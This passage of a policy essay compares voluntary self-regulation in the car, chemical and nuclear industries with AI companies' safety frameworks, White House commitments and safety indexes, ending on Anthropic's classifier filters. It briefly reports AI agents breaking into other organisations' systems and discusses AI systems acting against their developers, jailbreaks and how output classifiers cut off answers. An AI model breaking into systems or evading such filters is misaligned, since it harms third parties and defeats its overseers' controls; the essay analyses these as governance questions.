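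On November 24, 2026, NHTSA proposed to move the main deadline from September 2029 to September 2031. The 2029 deadline still stands until the agency takes public comments and issues a final version, though some coverage treated the extension as settled. NHTSA said the technology had not progressed as much as expected. In its preliminary tests, 2025 model-year cars had trouble consistently avoiding contact at high speed and in low light. In the notice, quoted in Land Line's *NHTSA*, the agency feared that carmakers might end up with vehicles they could not legally sell. Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, a campaign group, called the delay unnecessary. *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars* (Perez, 2026) reported that the group found the delay especially puzzling because NHTSA's parent department is speeding up the deployment of self-driving cars, which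 rely on automatic braking.

| | Pledge of 2016 | Federal rule of 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | 20 carmakers with over 99% of the new-car market | All makers of new light vehicles |
| Test | Reduce speed somewhat at 12 or 25 mph | Avoid a vehicle ahead at up to 62 mph; detect pedestrians day and night |
| Main deadline | September 2022 | September 2029, with a proposal to make it 2031 |
| Official estimate of benefit | 12,000 fewer injuries over three years | At least 24,000 fewer injuries and 360 fewer deaths a year |
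| Consequence of failing | Bad publicity | The carmaker cannot sell the vehicle |

If both estimates are right, one year of the rule would prevent twice as many injuries as the pledge's three-year head start. The comparison is rough because IIHS and NHTSA made the estimates eight years apart and for different purposes. On the same estimates, delaying the rule by two years would mean about 720 more deaths and 48,000 more injuries, provided carmakers could have met the 2029 deadline, which NHTSA now doubts.

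The pledge's head start over regulation has turned out to be longer than the three years its sponsors claimed. Their estimate implied that a rule would have made the brakes standard by about 2025, but the actual rule will not bind carmakers before 2029. Some of that gap exists only because the rule is much stricter than the pledge, and NHTSA might have finished a rule with the pledge's easy test much sooner. The pledge may also have crowded out regulation by making a rule seem less urgent.

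The carmakers pledged to install equipment they already knew how to make, but they sued over the rule that would force them to make it much better. A quick agreement was therefore possible only on a modest measure. Even so, the pledge did not stop Congress from demanding more five years later, and in the meantime millions of cars got at least the weaker brakes.

### Responsible Care in the chemical industry

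In 1984, an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and damaged the reputation of every chemical company, including those with good safety records. King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, report that favourable opinion of the US chemical industry fell from 30% to 14% during the 1980s, and that most people did not distinguish one company from another. Industries tend to adopt codes in these conditions. The researcher Jennifer Nash observes that trade associations have imposed environmental codes only in industries that people regard as unsafe, untrustworthy or lacking in self-control.

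The industry's main trade association, then called the Chemical Manufacturers Association, created Responsible Care in October 1989 and made it a condition of membership. The programme had ten principles and six codes, with more than 100 management practices in all. The codes covered subjects such as plant safety, pollution and emergency planning.

Most of these practices concerned how a company managed itself and left the results up to it. The pollution code, for example, called for ongoing reductions in waste but set no amount, so a firm could in theory comply by using less paper in its offices. Each company graded its own progress in a yearly report signed by its chief executive, and nobody outside the company had to verify it. The association could expel a member that persistently ignored the codes, but it had never done so when King and Lenox wrote. It relied on help and embarrassment,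 an approach one of its board members described as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". This was partly because antitrust law limits how far competitors may punish one another.

In 1990, 130 of the about 1,500 chemical firms in King and Lenox's data (9%) took part in the programme. But these firms were mostly large and owned about a third of the plants, and the association's members produced most of the industry's output by volume.

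### Members' pollution

Since 1987, US factories have had to report their emissions of listed toxic chemicals to a public federal database. King and Lenox used these reports to follow 3,606 plants from 1987 to 1996. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity, so that a pound of arsenic counted 5,000 times as much as a pound of isopropyl alcohol. They then compared each plant with others like it:

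Relative emissions = actual emissions − emissions expected for a plant of that size in that line of business

A firm's score was the average of its plants' scores, weighted toward larger plants. The scores of Responsible Care members improved more slowly than those of other firms, by a small but statistically significant amount. They should have improved faster if the program worked.

A second analysis looked at how firms changed when they joined or left the programme, which controls for lasting differences between members and non-members. It found no significant effect in either direction, but this is weak evidence because few firms joined or left during the period. King and Lenox were therefore cautious about claiming that the programme did harm, and more confident that it did not speed up members' progress.

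Meanwhile the whole industry cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half. The decline sped up after 1990, mostly among non-members. In one of King and Lenox's models, non-members' yearly rate of reduction rose by about 11 percentage points after the programme began, while members' rate rose by about 2. One possible explanation is that Responsible Care put pressure on non-members to cut emissions, by leading activists and regulators to focus on them. If so, comparing members with non-members would understate the programme's total benefit.

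The main weakness of such a comparison is that firms chose whether to join. Those that joined might have found pollution especially hard to reduce, in which case they would have made slow progress anyway. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, tried to correct for this with data on 3,278 plants over a longer period, from 1988 to 2001.

One of their methods relied on the fact that a company joins Responsible Care as a whole, while each plant pollutes separately. Suppose that local pressure forces Dow Chemical to clean up a plant in New Jersey. Dow then needs to do less to meet the Responsible Care codes, so it is more likely to join. If it joins, all its plants become members, including one in Louisiana that was under no such pressure. If companies that joined for reasons like this reduced pollution at their other plants, the programme probably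 caused the reduction.

The study found that membership in the programme raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% relative to comparable plants outside it. Average pollution in the sample was falling by 4% a year, so the increase amounts to losing nearly four years of progress.

The size of this effect is less certain than its direction. The method assumes that lessons from one plant do not help the company's other plants, which may not be entirely true. If lessons did spread, however, that should have made members look better. In an earlier draft with a somewhat smaller sample, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger found no average effect on pollution relative to plant size in most of their models, and an increase of 7% to 9% in several. None of these analyses showed that members reduced pollution more than similar plants did on average.

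### Adverse selection

Adverse selection occurs when a programme attracts the participants its organisers least want. Voluntary safety programmes are prone to it because membership is most valuable to firms with bad practices to hide. A heavy polluter is more likely than a clean firm to face protests, lawsuits and inspections. After an accident, it can also cite its membership as evidence that it took care. If outsiders cannot tell which members follow the rules, all of them look equally responsible.

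Suppose, with invented figures, that membership saves a clean firm $1 million a year in legal trouble and bad publicity, and saves a dirty firm $5 million. The clean firm already meets the code, but the dirty firm would have to spend $8 million a year to meet it. If nobody checks, the dirty firm joins, changes nothing and gains $5 million a year. Its conduct then makes membership less credible, so the clean firm benefits less and may leave.

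Without a penalty, even perfect inspection gives the dirty firm no financial reason to comply, unless the inspectors publish what they find. If they have a 50% chance of catching the firm, it will comply only if the penalty exceeds $16 million, because half of that equals the $8 million cost of complying. The association's harshest penalty is expulsion, which takes away only the $5 million that membership was worth, so the dirty firm would respond to strict enforcement by leaving. The programme would keep its honest members, but the worst polluter would carry on as before. A firm cannot escape a legal penalty by resigning from the association.

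King and Lenox's data fit this account fairly well. Firms were more likely to belong to the programme if they polluted more than similar firms or worked in dirtier parts of the industry. So were firms with well-known names, presumably because they had more reputation to lose. However, most of the first members already belonged to the association when it adopted the programme, so they can't have joined to hide behind it. Firms that joined between 1991 and 1996 provide a better test. They were also dirtier than firms that stayed out, but the difference was smaller, and King and Lenox found no sign of a rush by polluters to join. Members may also have looked dirtier simply because they reported their emissions more fully.

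Self-regulation can create moral hazard, where a firm relaxes its efforts after joining because membership protects it from scrutiny. *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities* (Lenox, 2004) discusses this problem along with adverse selection, which concerns who joins, and free riding, where a firm benefits from the industry's better reputation without contributing to it. Moral hazard would explain why Gamper-Rabindran and Finger found higher pollution among members even after correcting for which firms joined.

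### Members' accidents

The same programme seems to have done better on accidents. In *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?*, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran studied accidents that killed someone or put at least three people in hospital. They estimated that Responsible Care prevented about 3 such accidents a year for every 100 member plants, a 69% reduction. For accidents involving leaks, fires, explosions or breaches of rules related to the codes, the estimated reduction was 86%.

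Members actually had more accidents than non-members, at 1.59 and 1.12 per 100 plants a year. The large estimated benefit comes from a model that predicts members would have had 4.31 without the programme, almost four times the non-members' rate. The result was statistically significant only at the loose 10% level, and the effect on fatal accidents was not significant. Matching member plants with similar non-members gave a smaller reduction of 0.66 accidents per 100 plants. This estimate is easier to believe, and a reduction of that size would still have saved about $180 million a year.

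Finger and Gamper-Rabindran offer a plausible reason why Responsible Care could reduce accidents but not pollution. A company can prevent many accidents by getting its managers to pay attention to safety, and it then saves on insurance and legal claims. The programme helped to direct that attention by having chief executives sign the safety reports, plants audit themselves, and the heads of leading firms press laggards at regional meetings. Cutting pollution often requires expensive new equipment, and a firm might get nothing back for the money because the law did not restrict several of the reported chemicals.

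From 2005, the association required members to have an outside auditor certify them. Critics of the original programme had wanted this, but Li, Khanna and Vidovic, in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, found no statistically significant average effect on accidents at 1,136 plants. Serious accidents are rare, so a study of this size could miss a real improvement. But the result is also what we would expect from the invented example if auditors can find problems and nobody penalises companies for them.

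### The nuclear power institute

In March 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. Few people outside the plant received much radiation, but the accident turned many Americans against nuclear power. The companies that ran reactors understood that another accident at any one plant could close them all, which is why the political scientist Joseph Rees called his 1994 book on the industry *Hostages of Each Other*.

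Within the year, the operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), and every company with a US power reactor joined. About every two years, INPO sends each plant a team that usually includes experienced staff from other companies. The team spends a couple of weeks watching people work, compares what it sees with INPO's standards and gives the company a detailed list of faults. INPO also gives the plant an overall grade from 1 (best) to 5 (worst).

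INPO keeps these grades from the public but presents them to the heads of all the companies at a private annual meeting, where a chief executive whose plant did badly has to face the people whose businesses it endangers. The operators also jointly own a company that insures their plants against damage. It requires INPO membership and considers the grades when it sets premiums. Because the operators share one another's losses, they have a direct financial interest in the safety of the worst plant.

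The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), a federal agency, backs this self-regulation with its power to fine an operator or order it to shut a reactor. Rees called the NRC the "regulatory gorilla in the closet". King and Lenox write that INPO has twice shown the NRC its assessment of a plant. The agency then made its own inspection, and in one case it ordered a shutdown.

A backstop of this kind can work even if the regulator rarely acts. An operator that ignores INPO risks an order from the NRC that would cost far more than the repairs, so listening to INPO first is usually cheaper. Well-run plants also gain, because they know that others cannot save money indefinitely by neglecting safety. *Policing pollution*, a study for the Australian Institute of Criminology, argues similarly that, in the chemical industry, voluntary compliance by most firms may depend on coercing the few that would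 otherwise free-ride. The arrangement also gives the regulator some of the industry's expertise, which it would struggle to hire for itself.

American reactors have become much more reliable since 1980, when a typical reactor had about seven unplanned automatic shutdowns per 7,000 hours of operation (about ten months). By the late 1990s it had fewer than one. The reactors' output rose from less than 60% of capacity to about 90% in the 2000s. Output is only an indirect sign of safety, but plants that often break down are seldom safe. No US power reactor has had a meltdown since Three Mile Island.

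Rees credited INPO with much of the improvement, but the data can't separate its effect from those of other changes. The NRC tightened its own rules after 1979, including those on operator training and control rooms. From the late 1990s many states opened their electricity markets to competition, so a reliable reactor earned its owner more money, and companies with several plants bought some of the weaker ones. Staff also gained experience with designs that had been new in the 1970s. Every operator joined INPO at about the same time, so there are no non-members to compare with members. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger note that this makes the effect of self-regulation hard to measure in any concentrated industry. Meltdowns are also so rare that going decades without one is little evidence of how far the risk has fallen.

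The system has also failed. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that leaking acid had eaten through the thick steel of the reactor's lid, leaving only a thin inner lining to hold back the pressure. The corrosion had been developing for years, but neither INPO nor the NRC had caught it, so the NRC could not act as a backstop.

### Why the results differed

| | Braking pledge | Responsible Care before 2005 | Nuclear institute |
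|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of the measure | Modest, with systems already on sale | Low for better safety management, high for less pollution | High, but regulated companies could often pass it on to customers |
| Inspection | Anyone can check a car's equipment | Companies graded themselves | Expert teams about every two years |
| Penalties | None | Expulsion, which the association had not used by 2000 | Low grade before peers, higher premiums, possible referral to the regulator |
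| Shared reputation | Weak | Strong | Very strong |
| Backstop | NHTSA could write a rule | Regulators enforced the law but not the codes | The NRC could shut a plant |
| Result | Brakes standard on almost all light vehicles | Pollution no better or worse, accidents probably fewer | Large improvement with several possible causes |

Three industries are too few to show which feature mattered most, especially since the nuclear industry had nearly all of them. But the cost of a measure explains a good deal about whether companies adopted it. Carmakers faced no penalty and had little shared reputation to protect, yet they fitted a device they could afford. Chemical companies seem to have adopted safety habits that saved them money and neglected pollution cuts that did not. This supports Karnofsky's view that companies will accept safeguards that burden them only a little. It also suggests that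 expensive safeguards need much stronger enforcement than a trade association can supply alone.

A shared reputation gives companies a reason to start a programme, but it doesn't ensure that the programme works. King and Lenox point out that chemical companies were trying to protect their public image, and that pollution hurt them only by damaging that image. A trade association can improve an image through publicity while the pollution continues. Nuclear operators could rely less on publicity, because no advertising could have made up for a second meltdown.

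King and Lenox suspect that self-regulation needs penalties from "informed outsiders", who are independent of the industry and able to find out what each firm is doing. Their candidates are regulators, independent certifiers, journalists and campaign groups. In a later Tuck School of Business article, *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, King similarly wrote that effective programmes rely on pressure from campaign groups or the threat of government regulation, and often on outside checks. But outsiders need information, and the government often has to compel companies to provide it. Federal law already required factories to report their emissions, and without those reports researchers could not have discovered that Responsible Care was not reducing its members' pollution.

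The nuclear institute is the most attractive of the three models for AI, where a small number of developers could all suffer from one company's accident. But it would be the hardest to copy. When INPO began, most US power companies had local monopolies, so they could send their best engineers to fix another company's plant without losing customers to it. Frontier developers sell to the same customers and guard their methods closely, so they have much more to lose by letting rivals' staff inspect their work. The NRC could also already close reactors when the operators founded INPO. AI developers could agree to set up an inspection body, but only a government could give a regulator the power to shut down a developer that ignored that body.

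## The safety frameworks of AI companies

AI has no inspectorate like the nuclear industry's. Each developer writes its own safety framework, judges its own compliance, and can change the framework. These frameworks are still the most widespread voluntary safety measure in AI. They are a good test of Karnofsky's argument because he helped design them and the leading developers adopted them before any law required it.

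### From threshold to safeguard

In a framework, a company promises to apply certain safeguards if its models reach a given capability. It chooses those safeguards before it has a finished model that it is eager to sell.

Anthropic published the first framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. It grouped protections into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). ASL-2 applied to the models of that time, and the stricter ASL-3 would apply to more capable ones. In a review of the policy, Anthropic (2026) explained that it had left ASL-4 and above largely undefined because it could not yet tell which safeguards models that far in the future would need.

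A model crosses one threshold if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use a biological or chemical weapon that could do catastrophic damage. Anthropic begins with quick tests of biological knowledge. If a model does badly on them, the company can be confident that the risk is low, but its models now pass most of these tests. A high score doesn't prove that a novice could build a weapon with the model's help, so Anthropic also supported a long laboratory trial. The results were ambiguous, and more powerful models had come out by the time the trial finished.

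Anthropic applied its ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025. These include filters for dangerous content and stronger protection for the model's weights, the numbers that store what it has learned. A thief with the weights could run the model without any filters. Nine months later, Karnofsky's *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) stated that the company still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. In practice, Anthropic treated the threshold as crossed once it could no longer show that the risk was low.

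### How the frameworks spread

OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework in December 2023, three months after Anthropic's policy, and Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. Anthropic says its example encouraged both, though it may deserve only part of the credit. Karnofsky told 80,000 Hours that in 2023 he and METR, a nonprofit that studies dangerous capabilities in AI models, noticed that developers wanted to look responsible and set out to design something useful that the companies might adopt.

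Governments then spread the idea through the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, where sixteen companies signed the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments* (2024). The companies promised to publish a framework for severe risks by the next summit, held in Paris in February 2025. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below the limits they had set. They could change their approach later if they publicly explained why.

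Many companies waited until the last moment to publish their frameworks. Wildeford reported from Paris, in *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety*, that Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and the Emirati company G42 were releasing theirs, about 17 months after Anthropic. The table shows the status of the sixteen companies' frameworks at about that time, according to METR's undated list, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*.

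| Position in early 2025 | Seoul signatories |
|---|---|
| Had a framework before or by the Seoul summit | Anthropic, OpenAI, Google |
| Published one afterwards | Amazon, Cohere, G42, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, xAI (a draft) |
| Published something narrower | IBM, Samsung |
| Published nothing | Inflection AI, Mistral AI, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu AI |

Ten of the sixteen companies had therefore kept their promise, if xAI's draft is included. Four more companies signed after the summit. Later in 2025, METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* counted twelve published frameworks among all developers.

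Every leading American developer had a framework within a year and a half, which is quick for an industry-wide measure, and no legislature had to vote. Coverage was much weaker outside the United States. Mistral, the top European developer, missed the deadline, and the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba are not on METR's list. DeepSeek lets anyone download its models, so its absence could matter more than several other companies' signatures for harms that depend on the least protected model.

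The forum post *New voluntary commitments AI Seoul Summit* welcomed the pledge but noted that hardly anyone paid attention to what the existing frameworks contained or whether companies followed them. People mostly distinguished companies with a safety plan from those without one, so a developer could get most of the credit just by publishing a document.

### Promises to the White House

An earlier set of promises dealt with conduct, which is harder to check than publication. In July 2023 the White House secured eight voluntary commitments from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple joined in July 2024. Among other things, the companies promised to attack their own models to find dangerous behaviour (red-teaming), share information about risks, protect their model weights, reward outsiders who report flaws,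 and mark AI-generated images and audio. The White House did not set up a system to monitor whether they kept these promises.

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, broke the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, using the commitments' own wording. For each of the 480 pairs of company and indicator, two researchers separately looked for proof in documents the company itself had released by the end of 2024. They agreed on 76% of the pairs and settled the others in discussion with their co-authors. A company's score is the share of the 30 indicators it met.

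OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, followed by Anthropic at 80%, Google at 77% and Microsoft at 73%. Amazon and Meta each scored 67%. No other company scored above 53%, which was also the average, and Apple scored 13%. Scores on individual indicators varied even more.

| Indicator | Companies that met it, out of 16 |
|---|---|
| Report what the model can do | 16 |
| Take part in a forum for sharing information | 16 |
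| Share non-public information with the government | 2 (Anthropic, OpenAI) |
| Red-team for every risk named in the commitments | 2 (Anthropic, OpenAI) |
| Empower the trust and safety team | 2 (Google, Inflection) |
| Run a programme to detect threats from insiders | 1 (Anthropic) |
| Help citizens understand the technology | 0 |

Companies scored highest on promises that suited their business or required very little. To attract customers, a developer would describe its model's abilities even without a promise. Every company passed the indicator on forums by joining a consortium set up by a government agency, although Wang and colleagues could not tell whether members told one another about risks there. The highest-scoring commitment, on marking AI-generated content, averaged 92%, but half the companies had no image or audio models whose output they could mark. The other half averaged 84%.

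The companies scored lowest on their commitment to protect model weights. Eleven of the sixteen scored zero and none got full marks. The paper gives the average as 17% in its summary and 22.9% in its results, and the individual scores it reports fit the lower figure. The companies scored second lowest on rewarding outsiders who report flaws, with an average of 34%, and eight companies scored zero.

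A company that scored zero may still have kept its commitments, because only one of the eight required public reporting and a company may have good reasons to hide how it guards its weights. But several competitors disclosed something about their security, so total secrecy was probably unnecessary. The scoring was also lenient in places. Meta got the point for protecting children because it works with two child-safety organisations, even though encryption on its platforms prevents it from detecting some child sexual exploitation.

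Nobody knows what the companies would have done without the commitments. The first seven signatories scored 69% on average, and the next eight about 45%. Wang and colleagues suspect that the early signatories' ordinary practices already fitted the promises better. If so, the high scores owe less to the pledge than they appear to. In the chemical industry, by contrast, heavier polluters were more likely to join the voluntary program.

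### Grading the frameworks and the companies

After the Seoul deadline passed, The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group run by Tyler Johnston, published a tracker with a grade for each signatory. The group found that most of them, including Meta, Mistral and xAI, had fallen short on at least one part of the promise. Johnston graded each policy as written and, where he had evidence, as carried out. He advised readers not to take the letter grades too seriously, since they reflected one person's opinion of what makes a good framework. Anyone can check, however, whether a company published a framework by a certain date.

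The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for restrictions on advanced AI, grades companies more broadly. For its AI Safety Index, a panel of academics and governance experts uses public documents and information from the companies to grade each one in six areas: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance and accountability, and information sharing. Letter grades convert to numbers as they do at American universities, from 4.0 for an A to 0 for an F.

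The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) graded nine companies and gave none of them higher than a C+. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) reported scores of 2.66 for Anthropic, 2.28 for OpenAI and 2.01 for Google DeepMind. xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral received failing grades. Mistral came last, even though it is based in Europe, which has some of the strictest AI rules.

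The leading companies had improved only slightly in a year. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2025* (2025) had given Anthropic 2.64, OpenAI 2.10 and Google DeepMind 1.76. Even these small gains are uncertain, because a panel's standards can shift between editions. Companies also differ in how much they tell the reviewers. Only five of the eight companies in the December 2025 edition answered its survey, according to Fortune (2025). Every company in that edition got a D or an F for existential safety, which covers plans for controlling AI far more capable than people.

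The index measures how responsible a company looks to informed outsiders. It can't show that any particular model is safe, and a company can raise its score by disclosing more while its models become more dangerous. The White House study has a similar weakness because it also rewards disclosure. But the reviewers of the 2026 index also checked whether companies still stood by their earlier promises, and found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or removed commitments to pause development near a danger threshold, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026).

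### OpenAI's clause about its rivals

OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework in April 2025 and added a clause about competitors. If another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its requirements for that kind of risk. It must first confirm that this has happened and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

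The reasoning follows from the problem of the least protected model, so it depends on how many misusers would really go elsewhere.

Suppose, with invented figures, that OpenAI's safeguards stop 95% of attempts at misuse and that a rival releases an equally capable model whose safeguards stop 40%. If all misusers use the rival's model, OpenAI adds no risk by weakening its safeguards so that they stop only 41%. If half use only OpenAI's model and the other half use the rival's, the same change raises the number of successful attempts from 32.5 to 59.5 per hundred. The clause forbids the change in the second case, but OpenAI itself estimates the added risk, and it would be doing so while losing customers to the rival.

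The clause also makes less sense for AI systems that might act against their own developers. A rival's lower standards are a poor reason to relax in this case, because they don't make OpenAI's system easier to control, and two poorly controlled systems are probably more dangerous than one.

Clauses of this sort were part of the original idea. In 2023 METR suggested that a developer might continue despite inadequate safeguards if its rivals were doing so and it had tried every other way to stop them, including intensive lobbying for regulation. The developer would have to tell its staff, its board and the government that its work was no longer safe. OpenAI's clause requires a public announcement, but the company doesn't have to say that its work is no longer safe.

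### Anthropic drops its pledge to pause

Anthropic's old policy contained a stricter promise. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, describes it as a commitment to pause development and deployment if the company could not put adequate protections in place before a model reached the next level. Anthropic had restated it in October 2024 as a commitment "not to train or deploy models unless we have implemented adequate safeguards". However, the company reserved the right to revise key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones.

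Before abandoning the pledge, Anthropic narrowed one of its security standards. On May 14, 2025, it stopped requiring ASL-3 security to protect model weights from sophisticated insiders. Previously, the standard had excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a foreign state. Anthropic put the ASL-3 safeguards into effect the same month. It argued that few employees could steal a model and that people trying to make weapons were more likely to use a jailbreak. Even if that is correct, the change made the standard easier for the company to meet.

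Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on February 24, separates what the company will do regardless of what others do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Most of the demanding safeguards for future models are now in the second category, and Anthropic says it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

A narrower promise to delay remains for "highly capable" models, such as those that could speed up AI research enough to make two years of progress, at the 2018–2024 pace, in one year.

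| Situation | What Anthropic now promises |
|---|---|
| It has such a model, or soon will, and no rival is close | Delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead |
| Every rival with such a model has strong safeguards | Delay until its own safeguards are at least as good |
| A rival has a better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at no greater cost | Make a significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying |
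| A rival with such a model has weak safeguards | No promise to delay |

Anthropic considers the last situation likely enough to prepare for, and it is the one in which keeping the old pledge would have required the greatest sacrifice. The promises that remain also require strong evidence about what other companies are building in private. Anthropic admits that it will often lack this information and have to use its judgement.

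In place of the pledge, Anthropic must publish a roadmap of safety goals and, every three to six months, a report on the risks of its models. It calls the goals public targets that it will grade itself on, not hard commitments. If it goes ahead with a dangerous model partly because rivals pose similar risks, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that oversees the company's mission, must approve the report. Outside experts must review a report only if it covers a highly capable model and omits information readers would need to judge the risk.

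Anthropic then changed the policy four more times by July 8, 2026, according to the changelog in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). The company took 29 months to get from the first version to version 3.0, but less than five to get from there to version 3.4. Frequent changes need not be harmful, but they make it hard for outsiders to know which promises a company currently has to keep.

### Anthropic's reasons and Karnofsky's account

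Anthropic gives three reasons for the rewrite. Its tests could not show clearly whether a model had crossed a threshold, so it had a weak case for asking other companies and governments to act. The political climate had turned against regulation. And no company could put some of the highest safeguards in place alone. A report by the RAND Corporation, a research institute, had concluded that developers cannot currently protect model weights from the most capable state attackers, and would probably need help from national security agencies. Anthropic could have defined the higher levels to be easy to meet, but it thought this would undermine the purpose of the policy.

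Karnofsky led the work on the new version and had pushed for it since February 2025. That summer he told 80,000 Hours that developers had made promises they would not keep, and that neither he nor METR had intended the frameworks as unconditional promises to pause. They wanted the frameworks to spur companies into building safeguards and to serve as a prototype for regulation, and they expected companies to revise them often. He was surprised when people treated every revision as a betrayal, though he later accepted that Anthropic was responsible for giving the impression of a binding pledge.

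Karnofsky's main complaint about the old policy is that it distorted Anthropic's judgement. If the company concluded that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds, it might have to stop work for years while its rivals carried on, so he felt enormous pressure to find that models lacked the relevant abilities or that the safeguards were on track. He doesn't think the company ever reached an unreasonable conclusion, but he expected the pressure to grow. The distant goals were also too daunting to guide daily work. Staff could either pursue projects that would probably fail or make ordinary improvements and hope the requirements would not apply soon.

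Any promise by a company to police itself has this serious problem, which resembles the self-grading in Responsible Care. But if the danger is that a company will skew its own test results, Anthropic could have kept the promise and asked an outside body to run the tests. Karnofsky replies that there are hardly any suitable reviewers, since they would need deep expertise and no close ties to Anthropic. He concedes that the policy should ideally require outside review somewhat earlier than it does.

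Anthropic and Karnofsky also describe the race between developers differently. Anthropic's new policy describes it as a collective action problem, in which each company's safety depends on what the others do. Karnofsky still thinks some rivals would welcome a pause by Anthropic. This difference affects what the remaining promises can achieve. If most developers would slow down together, a promise to match careful rivals might help them do so. But if Karnofsky is right about the others, that promise will seldom apply, because it depends on rivals being careful. He expects these promises to have little effect in either direction.

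### The case against the rewrite

Axios reported that the 2026 index's reviewers described the changes at the four companies as "moving the goalposts" and said the changes had undermined safety frameworks across the industry. Their complaint is understandable, because a promise to stop is useful mainly when stopping would hurt the company, and these companies withdrew their promises as their models approached the point where the promises might have applied.

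Other critics asked Karnofsky why Anthropic couldn't have kept the pledge until it was about to break it, then invoked its right to revise and warned the world that its models were no longer safe. He admits that this would not have been obviously wrong. But he expects that the public would have dismissed the warning, because Anthropic could not have proved that the danger was high. He also expects that other developers would have learned that they could drop such promises without consequence. Developers may have learned the same thing from the rewrite that Anthropic did make.

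Critics also feared that lawmakers would not take the industry's safety recommendations seriously if the companies that made them would not follow them. Karnofsky thinks lawmakers might instead conclude that they can't leave safety to the companies, which he believes is true. One commenter on his post had expected Anthropic to weaken its commitments, and was sadder that Karnofsky seemed to be shirking responsibility for getting governments to regulate.

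Karnofsky is right that the old pledge was unlikely to make one company pause for long. He doubts that such a policy would significantly slow any frontier developer, and if it wouldn't, removing the promise is more honest than keeping it for show. (OpenAI and Anthropic did pause some work later in 2026, after their AI agents broke into other organisations' systems.) But the pledge gave employees and journalists a fixed standard to hold the company to. Anthropic can now go ahead with a risky model without breaking its word, as long as it publishes its reasoning.

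Anthropic has arguably also kept the commitments it made at the Seoul summit. These required companies not to build models whose risks they could not contain, but allowed them to change their approach if they explained why, and Anthropic explained its change at length. A study that checked only for compliance could therefore find the company fully compliant both before and after the change.

### Where a framework changed what a company did

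The best evidence that a framework reduced risk comes from the same biological threshold. Karnofsky believes that Anthropic would not have made its models so resistant to jailbreaks on this subject without something very much like its policy. Researchers prioritized the filters largely because the policy required them. Several departments then had to build them into the product, keep their costs down, handle complaints from customers whose harmless requests they blocked, and persuade the partners that sell Claude to use them too. Many of these people had other priorities, and a public goal that the leadership supported made it harder for them to refuse.

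Publishing the reasons for a safeguard also helped to keep it in place. When staff proposed loosening the filters or exempting a customer, someone would often point out that the company would have to explain the change in its next safety report. Karnofsky is describing the success of his own project, and he is unsure whether the safeguard deserved all the effort it received. But the safeguard did change a product, and a high disclosure score cannot show that a company has done that.

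The effect on security was less clear. The security team grew soon after Anthropic adopted the policy, and the team made a concerted effort to protect the model weights. Karnofsky now worries that this effort drew attention away from many small, dull improvements that would have protected the company more broadly. Staff also disagreed about whether the standard required Anthropic to stop a skilled employee from stealing a model. If it didn't, Karnofsky thinks Anthropic would probably have met the standard without some of its most prominent new measures, so the company could have kept its promise without gaining much protection.

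He concludes that a framework works best when its goals are ambitious but achievable. The record of other industries supports this. Carmakers fitted brakes they could already build. Similarly, AI developers adopted documents and filters that let them keep competing, but withdrew or qualified the promise that could have forced them to stop. That promise would have mattered most if the risks had turned out to be as grave as the developers feared.

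Publishing a framework looks more durable than any particular promise inside one, because California, New York and the European Union have since built the practice of publishing into their rules. Karnofsky finds that lawmakers are far more willing to require what developers already do than what no developer does yet. In February 2026, he thought no law had come close to requiring specific, ambitious safeguards or a pause.

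## Company safeguards against biological misuse

Karnofsky's best example of a framework changing a product is the filtering Anthropic built to stop people from getting help with biological weapons. It is one of the few AI safeguards with published figures for its cost and how much it blocks. Those figures can help test his claim that a safeguard may become cheap enough to be widely adopted. It is harder to estimate how much risk the filtering would remove once widely adopted.

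### How a filter screens a conversation

A classifier is a program that sorts things into categories, such as harmful and harmless text. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes Anthropic's first system of this kind, which used two classifiers. One read the user's request before the model answered. The other read the answer as the model wrote it and, after every word or part of a word, estimated how likely the whole answer was to be harmful. If the estimate passed a set limit, the system cut the answer off. Users could still watch an answer appear as the model produced it.

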